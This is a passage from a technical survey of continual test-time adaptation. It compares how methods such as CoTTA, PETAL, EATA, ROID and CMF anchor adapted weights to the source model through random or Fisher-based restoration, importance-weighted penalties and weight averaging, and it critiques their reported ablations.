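With one image per batch, the stream takes 16,000 steps. If α was 0.999 here too, the source weights' direct share of the teacher was only about a ten-millionth by the end, too little to explain the stability. Restoration is a plausible explanation, but Wang and colleagues report no version without it on this task. The flat scores also mean that CoTTA gained almost nothing from seeing the same weather again. It adapted within the first round and stayed at that level, as one would expect if restoration removed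 drift about as fast as the gradient steps added it.

### PETAL's source prior

Random restoration is as likely to undo useful changes as harmful ones. Brahma and Rai's method, PETAL, chooses which weights to restore by a rule rather than at random. It also anchors the model with a loss term that penalizes departures from the source model.

The loss comes from Bayesian statistics, which represents what data imply about a model's weights as a probability distribution over their possible settings. Training on the labelled source data produces the source posterior S(θ), which is high for weights that explain the source labels well. The deployed system can store this distribution even when it cannot store the source data.

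Bringing in the test images takes an extra assumption. A classifier models how labels depend on images, so an image without a label gives no reason to prefer one setting of the weights over another. Brahma and Rai assume that good weights are ones whose predictions agree with the teacher's. Under this assumption, the probability of θ falls exponentially as H rises, where H is the cross-entropy between the teacher's pseudo-label and the student's prediction. Multiplying the two factors and taking the logarithm gives, apart from a constant,

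log p(θ | source data, test images) = log S(θ) − (λ/M) Σ Hₘ

where the sum runs over M test images and λ sets how much they count. Maximizing this quantity lowers the teacher–student loss that CoTTA uses, while keeping the weights plausible in light of the source data. Dropping log S(θ) leaves CoTTA's loss, which is why Brahma and Rai call CoTTA a special case of their framework.

The exact posterior over millions of weights is out of reach. Brahma and Rai approximate it with a separate normal distribution for each weight, with mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ. The source term then amounts to a penalty of

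(θᵢ − μᵢ)² / (2σᵢ²)

on each weight. A weight that has moved by 0.05 incurs a penalty of 12.5 if its σ is 0.01, but only 0.125 if its σ is 0.1. The pull is therefore strongest on the weights that varied least in source training. PETAL multiplies the whole penalty by a tiny factor, between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹², which Brahma and Rai chose by measuring error on four extra types of corruption.

PETAL estimates μ and σ from copies of the weights saved while training the source model a little longer on its original data. It uses five copies for the CIFAR-10 model and eight for the ImageNet model, which are small samples for estimating a standard deviation. This preparation needs the source data once, before deployment. Adaptation then starts from the mean μ, so PETAL's source weights differ slightly from CoTTA's.

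### Which weights PETAL restores

After each update, PETAL computes a Fisher importance for every weight i of the student by squaring the gradient of the loss on the current batch:

Fᵢ = (∂L/∂θᵢ)²

It then restores the weights with the lowest values, the bottom 3% on the CIFAR streams and the bottom 0.3% on ImageNet-C. These are the weights to which the loss on the current batch is least sensitive. They aren't necessarily the ones that have drifted furthest, or the ones that matter least for the source data. Brahma and Rai's reasoning is that a weight irrelevant to the current images can return to its source value without erasing what the model has learned about recent conditions. (Penalties based on Fisher importance, which the next section covers, usually serve to protect weights that matter for the source data.)

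Suppose the squared gradients of the four weights in the earlier example are 0.16, 0.0004, 0.09 and 0.01, and the method restores one weight in four. The second weight has the smallest squared gradient, so it goes back to −0.20. The third weight, which the random mask picked, keeps its change.

A weight with a small gradient can still be important, because the gradient describes only the effect of a slight change. For example, if a weight w has a source value of 0 and a loss of (w − 2)², its gradient is zero once adaptation has brought it to 2. It then ranks as the least important weight, yet restoring it raises the loss from 0 to 4. The rule can also miss weights that need restoring. Wrong pseudo-labels may produce large gradients on the weights they corrupt, and a weight with large gradients at every step is never restored. Random restoration eventually reaches every weight, but in PETAL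 only the penalty limits the drift of weights that the rule does not restore.

Brahma and Rai compared several versions on CIFAR10-C, with five runs each:

| Method | Weights restored at each step | Error on CIFAR10-C (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CoTTA | 1%, at random | 16.29 |
| PETAL | None | 16.37 |
| PETAL | 1%, at random | 16.16 |
| PETAL | 3%, at random | 16.51 |
| PETAL | 3%, lowest Fisher importance | 15.95 |

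When both methods restore 3% of the weights, choosing by Fisher importance beats choosing at random by 0.56 points, many times the variation between runs. Restoring 3% at random is worse than restoring nothing, so the choice of weights matters. The advantage over the best random version is smaller, at 0.21 points, and on CIFAR100-C it is 0.16 (31.46% against 31.62%). These smaller margins may also slightly overstate the Fisher rule's advantage, because Brahma and Rai tuned its 3% rate on the extra corruptions but took the 1% rate for random restoration from CoTTA.

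The rule's advantage over 1% random restoration grows along the stream, much as the benefit of restoration did in CoTTA. On CIFAR10-C, the advantage averages about zero over the first five corruptions and 0.36 points over the last five. This supports Brahma and Rai's account that the rule keeps useful changes that random restoration would undo, since there are more such changes to keep later in the stream.

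Either kind of restoration lowers PETAL's error by at most 0.42 points, compared with 1.2 points in CoTTA's ablation. PETAL without restoration does about as well as complete CoTTA, so the source penalty and restoration may largely have the same effect.

The penalty might not explain all of that improvement, however, because PETAL also starts from different weights. On CIFAR100-C with random restoration, PETAL leads CoTTA by 1.7 points on the first corruption and by only 0.5 on the last. A remedy for accumulated drift should help more as the stream goes on, so a shrinking lead looks more like the result of a better starting model, though Brahma and Rai did not test this by running CoTTA from PETAL's starting weights. Over ten orders of the ImageNet-C corruptions, the complete method lowered the error only from 63.18% to 62.71%.

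### Restoring the teacher instead of the student

CoTTA and PETAL both restore weights in the student. In *CTTA-T*, a method for adapting language models that answer questions about a passage, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2025) apply the same random mask to the teacher instead. They expect the source values to keep the teacher from overfitting to temporary and noisy features of the current text, and they leave the student alone to avoid disturbing the weights that make the predictions.

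The second reason depends on which copy makes the final prediction. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) notes that the teacher usually makes it. This is true of CoTTA, but in CTTA-T the student makes it. Both methods therefore restore the copy that does not make the final predictions, so the argument about disturbing those predictions does not favor CTTA-T over CoTTA as Wang and colleagues designed it.

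When CoTTA restores a student weight, the teacher's copy also moves toward the source value, because the teacher is an average of past students. CTTA-T restores teacher weights instead, which leaves the student's copies unchanged, so the source model influences the student only through the pseudo-labels. A restored teacher weight also starts moving back toward the student's at the next averaging step. At a momentum of 0.99, it would close half its distance to a stationary student weight in 69 steps.

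Liu and colleagues tested two versions of XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model, after training on SQuAD, a set of questions about given passages. The second version, xTune, was also trained for robustness. The streams contained seven or eleven tasks in varying orders. The tasks included questions garbled by speech recognition, typing or translation errors, questions in Spanish, Chinese and Arabic, and passages from other sources. The scores are the percentage of answers that exactly match the reference, averaged over six streams.

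| Exact matches (%) | XLM-RoBERTa | xTune |
|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 54.23 | 58.45 |
| Student and teacher only | 40.68 | 46.01 |
| CoTTA | 39.09 | 53.90 |
| CTTA-T without restoration | 47.63 | 55.72 |
| Complete CTTA-T | 55.86 | 59.41 |

Without restoration, CTTA-T does worse than the unadapted model. With it, the method beats the unadapted model by 1.6 points on the standard version and 1.0 on xTune. Removing restoration lowers performance by 8.2 points on the standard version, while removing either of the method's other two additions, a filter for unreliable pseudo-labels and a variable teacher momentum, lowers it by at most half a point. Restoration helps more on longer streams, adding an average of 5.5 points on the seven-task streams and 11.0 on the eleven-task ones.

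With restoration, the order of tasks also has almost no effect on scores. Scores on the three long streams range from 39.5% to 51.9% without restoration and from 57.6% to 57.7% with it. The unadapted model gets 55.9% on those streams. Such uniform scores, slightly above the unadapted model's, suggest that restoration keeps the student close to its starting behaviour and allows only a small, steady improvement.

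CoTTA's poor scores are not clear evidence against restoring the student. Liu and colleagues say its restoration overwrote sensitive weights and sped up the accumulation of errors, but CoTTA also differs from CTTA-T in several other ways. For instance, they had to replace its image augmentations with random deletion and replacement of words, which can change the answer to a question. Compared with the plain student and teacher, CoTTA did 1.6 points worse on the standard model and 7.9 points better on xTune, so its additions aren't consistently harmful. The direct test would move restoration from the teacher to the student within CTTA-T, but their ablations only remove it.

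*SloMo-Fast* (Iftee, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) uses two teachers for image classification and applies random restoration to the slow one. The fast teacher is the usual average of the student, but the slow teacher takes its own gradient steps on its normalization parameters, so it can accumulate errors directly. Restoration follows each of those steps. The final prediction adds the scores of the student and the slow teacher, so restoration here changes weights that make the predictions.

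## Penalizing changes to important weights

A penalty in the loss pulls every adapted weight toward its source value at every step, whereas random restoration fully resets a few weights and leaves the rest alone. The penalty can be stronger for the weights whose changes would do the most damage.

### From equal springs to unequal ones

The simplest penalty adds the squared drift to the adaptation loss L:

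L(x; θ) + (λ/2) Σ (θᵢ − θ₀ᵢ)²

The sum runs over the adapted weights, and λ sets the penalty strength. The penalty's gradient for each weight is λ(θᵢ − θ₀ᵢ), so the pull toward the source value grows in proportion to the drift. This pull depends only on the weight's current value, not on how many steps have passed.

A uniform penalty restrains important and unimportant weights equally, which can make a new task hard to learn. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, trained a network on a series of digit-recognition tasks, each with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed order. Without a penalty, the network learned the second task and forgot the first. An equal penalty on all weights preserved much more of the first task, but the network could no longer learn the second properly. Their method, elastic weight consolidation,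 penalizes changes more heavily for the weights that matter most to the old task. With it, the network learned the second task well without forgetting the first.

In a replication with the same title, Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) tested elastic weight consolidation on shuffled and rotated digits. They also found that it forgets much less than training without a penalty but learns new tasks slightly less efficiently.

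### Importance as a Gaussian approximation

Kirkpatrick and colleagues derive the stiffness of each spring from Bayes' rule. If A is the source data and B is the new data, and the two are independent, then

log p(θ | A, B) = log p(B | θ) + log p(θ | A) + constant

The first term on the right is the negative of the loss on the new data. The second is the logarithm of the source posterior, which PETAL also approximates. Training ends near a peak of this distribution, where the slope is zero. Close to the peak, and ignoring interactions between weights, only a squared term remains:

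log p(θ | A) ≈ constant − ½ Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ₀ᵢ)²

This is the logarithm of a Gaussian (normal) distribution centred on θ₀, with variance 1/Fᵢ for weight i. A large Fᵢ means that the fit to the source data worsens quickly as the weight moves. Substituting this into the first equation and reversing the sign gives the loss for elastic weight consolidation, with λ setting how much the old data counts:

L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ₀ᵢ)²

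PETAL's source penalty has the same form, with 1/σᵢ² in place of Fᵢ.

Strictly, Fᵢ should be a second derivative. Kirkpatrick and colleagues instead use the Fisher information, which matches the second derivative near a minimum but needs only first derivatives. The usual estimate takes the gradient of the log-probability of each example's label, squares it, and averages the squares over the examples. Squaring before averaging prevents gradients of opposite sign from canceling. If a weight's gradient is 1 for one image and −1 for another, the average gradient is 0 but the average squared gradient is 1. PETAL squares the gradient of a whole batch, so it can miss a weight whose gradients cancel across images.

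This derivation doesn't fully cover test-time adaptation. In the digit experiments, the new task had true labels, so the penalty balanced two sound objectives. Entropy minimization uses no labels and can reinforce the model's mistakes, so the penalty also has to limit harmful learning. The derivation justifies the penalty only as a way to preserve old knowledge.

### EATA's version

Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, combined the penalty with the sample filter described earlier. EATA updates only the normalization parameters, and it minimizes

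S(x) E(x; θ) + β Σ ω(θᵢ) (θᵢ − θ₀ᵢ)²

Here E is the entropy and S(x) is the filter. S(x) is zero for the images that the filter skips, with the entropy threshold set at 40% of the maximum. For the rest it grows as the entropy falls, so confident images count for more. The coefficient β sets the overall strength of the penalty, and ω is the Fisher importance:

ω(θᵢ) = (1/Q) Σ (∂ℓ(x_q, ŷ_q)/∂θ₀ᵢ)²

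The sum runs over Q unlabelled images that resemble the source data. For each image, ℓ is the cross-entropy with the source model's top class ŷ_q as the label. EATA computes ω once, before adaptation, and uses the same values for every later shift.

Niu and colleagues used 2,000 images, which takes 2,000 extra forward and backward passes. In a test on Gaussian noise, the results were stable with 300 or more images. They set β to 1 for CIFAR-10 and 2,000 for ImageNet so that the two parts of the loss would have similar magnitudes. For a ResNet-50, the penalty adds 9.8 MB of GPU memory to the 5,675 MB that TENT uses with batches of 64.

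Using the model's own top class as the label can let a few uncertain images dominate ω. With two classes, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the raw score has a magnitude of 1 − p, where p is the probability of the predicted class. Its square is 0.0001 at p = 0.99 and 0.16 at p = 0.6, a ratio of 1,600. The true curvature, p(1 − p), is 0.0099 and 0.24 at the same two values, a ratio of only about 24. Weights that mainly support very confident predictions therefore receive less protection than they would under the Gaussian argument.

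A small example shows what unequal importance buys. Suppose that the adaptation loss for two weights is (d₁ − 0.1)² + (d₂ − 0.1)², where d₁ and d₂ are their drifts, so that without a penalty both would move by 0.1. Adding βω d² for each weight shifts the minimum to 0.1/(1 + βω). With β = 2,000:

| | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Importance ω | 0.0045 | 0.00005 |
| Penalty coefficient βω | 9 | 0.1 |
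| Drift without a penalty | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Drift with EATA's penalty | 0.010 | 0.091 |
| Drift with a coefficient of 9 for both | 0.010 | 0.010 |

Both penalties limit the important weight to a tenth of the movement that would minimize the loss. EATA's penalty allows 59% of the possible reduction in the loss, while the equal penalty allows 19%. EATA's is the better choice as long as moving the second weight really is harmless.

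### Accuracy on source images

Niu and colleagues ran EATA through all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, with 50,000 images each and no resets, and tested it on the original validation images after each corruption. They plot the accuracy on these clean images and describe it as very close to its level before adaptation. TENT's accuracy on clean and corrupted images dropped rapidly after the first three corruptions, eventually to 0%.

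The clean test was somewhat lenient because each model kept adapting as it processed the clean images, so a drifted model could recover partway through. The comparison with TENT also doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because TENT lacks EATA's filter.

ETA, which is EATA without the penalty, is a fairer comparison. After adaptation to Gaussian noise, Niu and colleagues found that EATA was much more accurate than ETA on clean images and about equally accurate on the noisy ones. On short runs, the penalty raises error only slightly. When both methods restarted from θ₀ at each ImageNet-C corruption, the mean error was 51.9% for ETA and 52.2% for EATA. On CIFAR10-C, averaged over all five severities, it was 19.4% for ETA and 19.7% for EATA. Without resets, EATA had a mean error of 52.0% on ImageNet-C, so adapting continuously over 750,000 images did not reduce its accuracy.

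### Whether source-like images are available

A deployed system may never see an image that resembles its training data. The CCC streams, for instance, are too difficult throughout to include any. Niu and colleagues suggest using an out-of-distribution detector, which flags inputs unlike the training data, to pick source-like images from the test stream. This works if the stream includes some normal images. In permanent fog, a detector could only pick the least foggy images, and ω would then measure how important each weight is for recognizing things in fog. Their experiments varied the number of images used for ω but not how closely those images resembled the source data, so it is unknown how much a poor selection would hurt performance.

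The objection is weaker when the people who trained the model cooperate. EATA needs one importance value per adapted weight, about 53,000 for a ResNet-50, and the trainers can compute these from their own data and ship them with the model without sharing any images. PETAL already requires more preparation. If a model comes without these values, a few hundred ordinary photographs may be close enough to the training data for a general image classifier, but the problem remains for models trained on medical scans or factory camera images.

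### What the penalty adds on long streams

Lim and colleagues reran ETA and EATA on streams long enough for drift to do serious damage. They also ran ETA with a full reset every 1,000 steps, which shows how closely a much cruder method can match the penalty's benefit.

| Accuracy (%) | Source model | ETA | EATA | ETA with full resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCC-Easy | 33.9 | 43.2 | 49.5 | 49.5 |
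| CCC-Medium | 16.9 | 19.0 | 39.2 | 39.4 |
| CCC-Hard | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 9.8 |
| ImageNet-C, 750,000 images | 18.0 | 43.6 | 47.8 | 46.4 |
| ImageNet-C, four corruptions, 20 visits | 3.1 | 35.9 | 36.3 | 34.7 |

The penalty makes the largest difference on CCC-Medium, where it raises accuracy by 20 points. ETA's accuracy also varies widely there, from 3.4% to 28.4% over the nine streams, while EATA's stays between 36.9% and 41.6%. On the stream where ETA does worst, EATA scores 40.5%.

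The penalty is not enough on CCC-Hard, where EATA beats ETA on all nine streams but beats the unadapted model on only one. Full resets reach 9.8% accuracy, which shows that there are much better models than EATA's within 1,000 steps of θ₀, but the penalty doesn't keep the model among them. Combining the penalty with resets raises accuracy to 11.1%, so the penalty is still useful when resets regularly remove the drift it allows.

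Low source accuracy alone can't explain the failure. The source model gets only 3.1% on the four repeated corruptions, yet ETA reaches 35.9% without an anchor. But that stream is much shorter than CCC-Hard.

Lim and colleagues also cycled 20 times through four image styles from ImageNet-D109. ETA's accuracy fell from 41.2% on the first visit to 34.2% on the last, while EATA's went from 41.6% to 41.3%. On the four ImageNet-C corruptions, neither method lost accuracy, and EATA's penalty added about half a point throughout.

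EATA's importance estimates require source-like images and gradients computed in advance. A full reset needs neither, so EATA should outperform it to justify using them. The two methods perform equally well on CCC-Easy and CCC-Medium. EATA leads by 1.4 points on the longer ImageNet-C stream and by 1.7 points on the four repeated corruptions, perhaps because it never discards everything the model has learned.

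### Whether importance identifies the dangerous weights

EATA's premise is that drift in the weights that matter most for source accuracy leads to collapse. The gap between ETA and EATA shows that pulling weights toward θ₀ helps, but an equal pull on every weight might have helped as much. A direct test would be to rerun the long streams with ω replaced by its average, or with its values shuffled among the weights. Neither Niu and colleagues nor Lim and colleagues report such a comparison. The failure of equal penalties in the digit experiments is only indirect evidence, because those networks had to learn a whole new task using all their weights, whereas EATA adjusts normalization parameters for a task the model has already been trained on.

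Kirkpatrick and colleagues measured how far the Fisher importances of two tasks overlap in each layer. When the tasks differed only in the arrangement of a small central square of pixels, the network relied on similar weights throughout. When they differed in nearly the whole image, the overlap shrank in the layers near the input but persisted near the output, presumably because both tasks had the same digit labels. Image corruptions also change the input but not the labels, though the change is far less drastic. An importance estimate from clean images may therefore miss weights in early layers that matter on corrupted images, and be more reliable near the output.

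The premise may hold best in the layers near the output, which would help if collapse starts there. There is some evidence that it does. Lim and colleagues found that resetting only the half of the layers nearest the output gave 37.9% average accuracy across the three CCC levels, compared with 35.4% for resetting all layers.

A more serious problem is that ω rates each weight separately, while collapse probably involves many weights moving together. Suppose that n weights contribute equally to the score for "cat", each with importance F, and that each moves by d in the direction that raises the score. The score shifts by nd, so the source loss rises by about ½Fn²d². Without interactions between weights, the Gaussian approximation gives only ½Fnd², which is a thousandth of that rise when n is 1,000. If the weights drifted randomly, their effects would largely cancel and the approximation would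 be about right. But a growing bias toward one class pushes every contributing weight in the direction that favours that class, and the penalty underestimates the damage most in this case.

This could explain why EATA holds up on CCC-Medium and fails on CCC-Hard, where more of the updates are wrong. A simpler explanation is that β = 2,000 is too weak for CCC-Hard. A sweep over β would help distinguish the two. If a stronger penalty prevented collapse and still let the model reach roughly the 9.8% achieved by full resets, then β was too weak. If it stopped useful adaptation before it prevented collapse, the weighting would be the more likely cause.

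### Importance that goes out of date

EATA measures importance at θ₀, but the approximation behind this measure holds only near θ₀. Suppose a weight supports predictions that the source model makes with 99% confidence. Its squared gradient is tiny, and so is its ω. If drift reduces the confidence to 60%, the squared gradient grows 1,600-fold in the two-class case above, but EATA keeps using the old ω. The penalty therefore stays weak even though a further change in that weight could now flip the prediction.

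Kirkpatrick and colleagues did update their estimates in a later experiment, in which a network learned ten Atari games in turn. Each time the game changed, they recomputed the Fisher information and added a penalty for moving away from the current weights, but only for games the network had played for at least 20 million frames. Those weights were worth protecting because the network had learned them from game scores. Test-time adaptation has no such check, so if a model has drifted into calling dogs cats, importance estimated from its own predictions protects the weights behind that mistake. Errors in the stream cannot corrupt a fixed ω, although it does go out of date.

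Tan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, extended EATA and kept its Fisher penalty. They replaced its adaptation loss, which always pushes the model toward higher confidence, with one that lowers confidence on uncertain images.

Lim and colleagues do re-estimate importance. Their method, ASR, resets part of the network when its predictions become too concentrated on a few classes. On every batch ASR squares the gradient of the loss, and it averages these squares equally until the next reset. It then blends the result into a longer-running average, giving the older values a weight of 0.9. (ASR's penalty pulls toward past adapted weights, averaged in the same way, and not toward θ₀.)

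When ASR was built on Marsden and colleagues' weight-ensembling method, removing this penalty lowered average accuracy over the three CCC levels from 38.3% to 37.8%. Keeping the penalty but accumulating ASR's estimates with only an equally weighted average lowered accuracy further, to 36.5%.

Another experiment delayed each reset, which let more of the damaged weights into the averages. On the four repeated corruptions, with ASR built on ETA, the longer of two delays cut mean accuracy from 36.9% to 28.3%. ETA alone scored 35.9%. Lim and colleagues take this as evidence that errors accumulated just before a reset corrupt the averages. But the delay also kept a damaged model running longer, which must account for some of the loss.

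ASR works slightly better without EATA's fixed penalty. It scores 51.2%, 41.9% and 17.1% on the Easy, Medium and Hard streams when built on ETA, and 50.4%, 40.8% and 16.2% when built on EATA. By contrast, with full resets every 1,000 steps, EATA's penalty raised accuracy at all three levels. One likely reason is that in ASR, EATA's penalty pulls toward θ₀ while ASR's own penalty pulls toward what the model has since learned. ASR changes both the target and the importance estimates, so its results don't show whether refreshing ω alone would help EATA.

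## Averaging the adapted weights with the source weights

After each gradient step, weight ensembling replaces the adapted weights with a weighted average of those weights and the source weights θ₀. It doesn't change the loss, whereas a penalty acts through the loss and competes with the adaptation gradient. Weight ensembling needs a copy of the source weights, but no source images or importance estimates. It assumes that averaging two networks' weights gives a network that still works.

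### Why two sets of weights can be averaged

The assumption usually fails for networks trained separately. Suppose two networks both recognize cats by their ears and whiskers. One detects ears with its first internal unit and whiskers with its second, and the other does the reverse. Each works well, but in the averaged network both units respond to the same blend of ears and whiskers. Networks fine-tuned from one checkpoint (a saved set of weights) tend to avoid this problem because they start with the same arrangement, and a little more training rarely changes it. Their weights usually stay in the same basin, a region where the loss is low throughout, so weighted averages of them have low loss too.

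Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues used this in 2021 in WiSE-FT, a method for fine-tuning CLIP. CLIP is an OpenAI model that learned to match images with text from 400 million examples. Fine-tuning it on ImageNet makes it much more accurate there but less accurate on other kinds of images. WiSE-FT averages the original and fine-tuned weights once, after training. The averaged network stayed accurate on ImageNet and was much better than the fine-tuned one on other kinds of images. Marsden and colleagues expect the same loss of generalization in any model fine-tuned on less varied data than it was originally trained on, and a stream of foggy photographs is much less varied than ImageNet.

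WiSE-FT's fine-tuning used true labels, so its success might not carry over to models that learn from their own predictions. Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Ensemble via Linear Mode Connectivity*, tested this on ImageNet-C. They adapted two copies of a model to different corruptions and then blended their weights in steps of 10%. They call two models linearly connected if every blend satisfies

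Acc((1 − w)θ₁ + wθ₂) ≥ (1 − w) Acc(θ₁) + w Acc(θ₂)

where w runs from 0 to 1. If the two models score 60% and 50%, for example, their midpoint must score at least 55%. Blends of the adapted models could beat both originals, on the two corruptions used for adaptation and on the others. They often did about as well as averaging the two models' predictions, which requires running both networks. The match was looser for very different corruptions, such as noise and blur, but blending still helped.

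The evidence for an anchor is indirect, because Kim and colleagues connected two adapted models to each other, not to the source model. But if their explanation is right and light fine-tuning changes a network's outputs almost linearly around θ₀, averaging the adapted weights with θ₀ should work too.

The low-loss connection between weights can also break during adaptation. Kim and colleagues ran TENT alongside a second network that averaged TENT's past weights, and measured the loss barrier, which is how far the loss rises along the straight line between the two networks' weights. The averaged network was more accurate than TENT under glass blur. Under shot noise, TENT collapsed, the barrier rose sharply as the collapse began, and the averaged network also got worse. Averaging may not repair a model that has already collapsed, so it has to prevent the collapse.

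### ROID's rule

ROID, the method of Marsden and colleagues, applies the average after every update:

θ ← αθ + (1 − α)θ₀

They set α to 0.99. If a weight's source value is 0.50 and a gradient step takes it to 0.60, averaging brings it back to 0.599. One application barely matters, but the rule multiplies the whole drift by 0.99 at every step (for plain gradient descent, much like a penalty on the squared drift that treats all weights equally). Writing gₛ for the change made by the gradient at step s, the drift after t steps is

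θₜ − θ₀ = Σ αᵗ⁻ˢ⁺¹ gₛ, summed over s = 1 to t

Without averaging, the drift would be the sum of all the changes. With α at 0.99, each change shrinks by half in 69 steps, slightly fewer than one corruption lasts in the shorter ImageNet-C stream.

The formula resembles the mean teacher's, but the mean teacher averages the student's past weights, so the direct share of θ₀ shrinks over time. ROID adds θ₀ again at every step, which shrinks the contribution of old gradient steps instead. ROID also uses a single network, so it makes the next predictions with the averaged weights and applies the next gradient step to them.

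ROID updates and averages only the normalization parameters, so storing a second copy of them takalmost no memory. Averaging is also safer because the other weights are frozen, which largely fixes what each channel detects. On networks with batch normalization, ROID estimates the means and standard deviations from the current batch and does not average them with the source model's. Even if α were 0, a ResNet-50 would therefore have the batch-statistics model's 68.6% error on ImageNet-C rather than the source model's 82.0%.

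### Adapting to a single corruption

Marsden and colleagues directly tested for loss of generalization. They ran TENT on a ResNet-50 using 40,000 images with one ImageNet-C corruption at severity 3, then tested the adapted model on the remaining 10,000 images under every corruption, and on clean images. They repeated this for each corruption, with learning rates of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³.

The higher learning rate improved accuracy on the corruption used for adaptation and on similar ones, but raised the error on other corruptions and on clean images. Averaging the weights with θ₀ removed most of this damage and still allowed good adaptation, judging by their plots, which give no exact figures. They set the pull toward θ₀ to five times the learning rate, so it was stronger in the run with the higher learning rate.

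Wrong pseudo-labels cause only part of the damage. Training on true labels instead still raised the error on other corruptions in some cases. A model can overfit to one corruption even when the labels are correct, so a perfect teacher would not remove the need for an anchor.

The experiment measures accuracy on the other corruptions immediately after adaptation, but not how quickly the model could then adapt to them. It also does not show that averaging is better than adapting less. That would require the averaged model to do better on the other corruptions than a model adapted with a lower learning rate that had the same gain on the first corruption.

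In the earlier test with 50,000 clean images after each corruption, where CoTTA kept getting worse, ROID nearly matched the unadapted model and did slightly better than EATA. But the test suits ROID particularly well, because the model keeps adapting on the clean images. Processing them in batches of 64 takes 782 steps, after which less than a thousandth of the earlier drift is left, so ROID recovers its source accuracy here by discarding what it learned from the last corruption.

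### What averaging adds

ROID's loss also guards against collapse. It gives more weight to images whose predictions are confident and differ from the recent average prediction, and it skips those that differ least. The table compares ROID with and without averaging. Both versions use this loss and leave out two later additions. The ImageNet results are for a ResNet-50 except in the last row.

| Error (%) | Unadapted | Without averaging | With averaging |
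|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100-C, one corruption after another | 46.4 | 31.1 | 29.5 |
| ImageNet-C, one corruption after another | 82.0 | 60.8 | 56.2 |
| ImageNet-D109, one style after another | 58.8 | 52.0 | 48.9 |
| ImageNet-R, a single stream | 63.8 | 51.1 | 52.3 |
| ImageNet-Sketch, a single stream | 75.9 | 64.1 | 65.5 |
| CIFAR10-C, all corruptions shuffled together | 43.5 | 26.9 | 29.1 |
| ImageNet-C, sorted by class, ViT-B-16 | 60.2 | 91.6 | 44.7 |

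Averaging helps when one narrow distribution follows another. It lowers performance by more than a point on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, where the distribution shift never changes, and by about two points when every batch mixes all the corruptions of CIFAR10-C. We would expect this if averaging protects generalization, because in neither case does the model adapt to one narrow corruption and then move on to another.

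The last row differs because the images are sorted by class. The model sees long runs of images with nearly identical labels, which push it to predict the same class for everything. The weighted loss alone could not prevent failure, but adding averaging brought the error well below the unadapted model's.

On the ordinary streams, weighting the loss reduces the error more than averaging does. Across six datasets, weighting cut the mean error from 52.6% to 46.1%, and adding averaging cut it to 45.0%. Marsden and colleagues tried averaging without weighting only in the single-corruption test, but Lee and Chang (2024) tried it on whole streams, in an ablation of their own method in *Continual Momentum Filtering on Parameter Space for Online Test-Time Adaptation*. They combined a fixed 1% pull toward θ₀ with TENT's entropy loss on three transformers, ViT-B-16, Swin-B and data2vec.

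| Error (%) | Network | Unadapted | TENT | TENT's loss with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | ViT-B-16 | 60.2 | 54.5 | 57.4 |
| ImageNet-C | Swin-B | 64.0 | 64.0 | 64.2 |
| ImageNet-C | data2vec | 51.8 | 51.9 | 52.9 |
| ImageNet-D109 | ViT-B-16 | 53.6 | 83.3 | 54.5 |
| ImageNet-D109 | Swin-B | 51.4 | 66.4 | 51.6 |
| ImageNet-D109 | data2vec | 48.0 | 62.9 | 48.5 |

Averaging restored TENT's accuracy on ImageNet-D109, but only to about that of a model that never adapts. On ImageNet-C with ViT-B-16, it removed half of TENT's gain. An anchor can limit the harm from a poor loss function, but any gains in accuracy have to come from the loss function.

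Marsden and colleagues tested the complete method, ROID, with 31 networks on four datasets. It beat the unadapted model every time except with two small MobileNets on ImageNet-Sketch, where the batch statistics were already poor. On ViT-B-16, CoTTA and Robust Mean Teacher did worse than no adaptation, while ROID had 45.0% error on ImageNet-C.

### How strong the pull should be

Marsden and colleagues varied α on the shorter ImageNet-C stream, which takes about 1,170 steps. The table adds the number of steps an old change takes to shrink by half.

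| α | Steps to halve | ResNet-50 error (%) | Swin-B error (%) | ViT-B-16 error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 63.0 | 57.0 | 55.3 |
| 0.95 | 14 | 60.0 | 53.4 | 51.8 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 56.1 | 49.7 | 47.0 |
| 0.995 | 138 | 56.3 | 50.1 | 46.7 |
| 0.9975 | 277 | 57.0 | 50.8 | 46.7 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 58.4 | 51.9 | 47.4 |
| 0.99975 | 2,772 | 60.1 | 53.4 | 47.9 |

Values of α from 0.99 to 0.9975 work about equally well, so α doesn't need careful tuning on this stream. At 0.99975 the averaging has little effect before the stream ends, and the ResNet-50's error is close to the 60.8% it has without averaging. Pulling the model too strongly toward the source weights does more harm than pulling it too weakly, especially for ViT-B-16, which loses 8.6 points at the strong end of the range and 1.2 at the weak end.

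That asymmetry probably depends on the stream being short. A weak anchor has little time to fail in 1,170 steps. A CCC stream has about a hundred times as many steps. Marsden and colleagues report the sweep only for this stream, but the same sweep on CCC-Hard would be more informative.

### An anchor that moves

With a fixed anchor, the model keeps losing what it has learned, including the useful parts. Lee and Chang argue that this makes the model too rigid, so their method, Continual Momentum Filtering (CMF), lets the anchor follow the adapted weights. CMF borrows from the Kalman filter, a standard technique for estimating a hidden quantity from noisy measurements. To track a car, a Kalman filter predicts the car's position from its last known motion and then corrects the prediction with a GPS reading. The size of the correction depends on how uncertain the prediction and the reading are.

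In CMF, the hidden quantity is a set of good weights, and the adapted weights θ are the noisy measurement. The current estimate μ of the good weights, which starts at θ₀, serves as the anchor. After every gradient step, CMF does the following:

1. It pulls the anchor toward the source weights, μ ← αμ + (1 − α)θ₀, and updates the anchor's uncertainty, Σ ← α²Σ + q.
2. It moves the anchor toward the adapted weights, μ ← βμ + (1 − β)θ, where β = r/(Σ + r), and reduces the uncertainty, Σ ← βΣ.
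3. It pulls the adapted weights toward the anchor, θ ← γθ + (1 − γ)μ.

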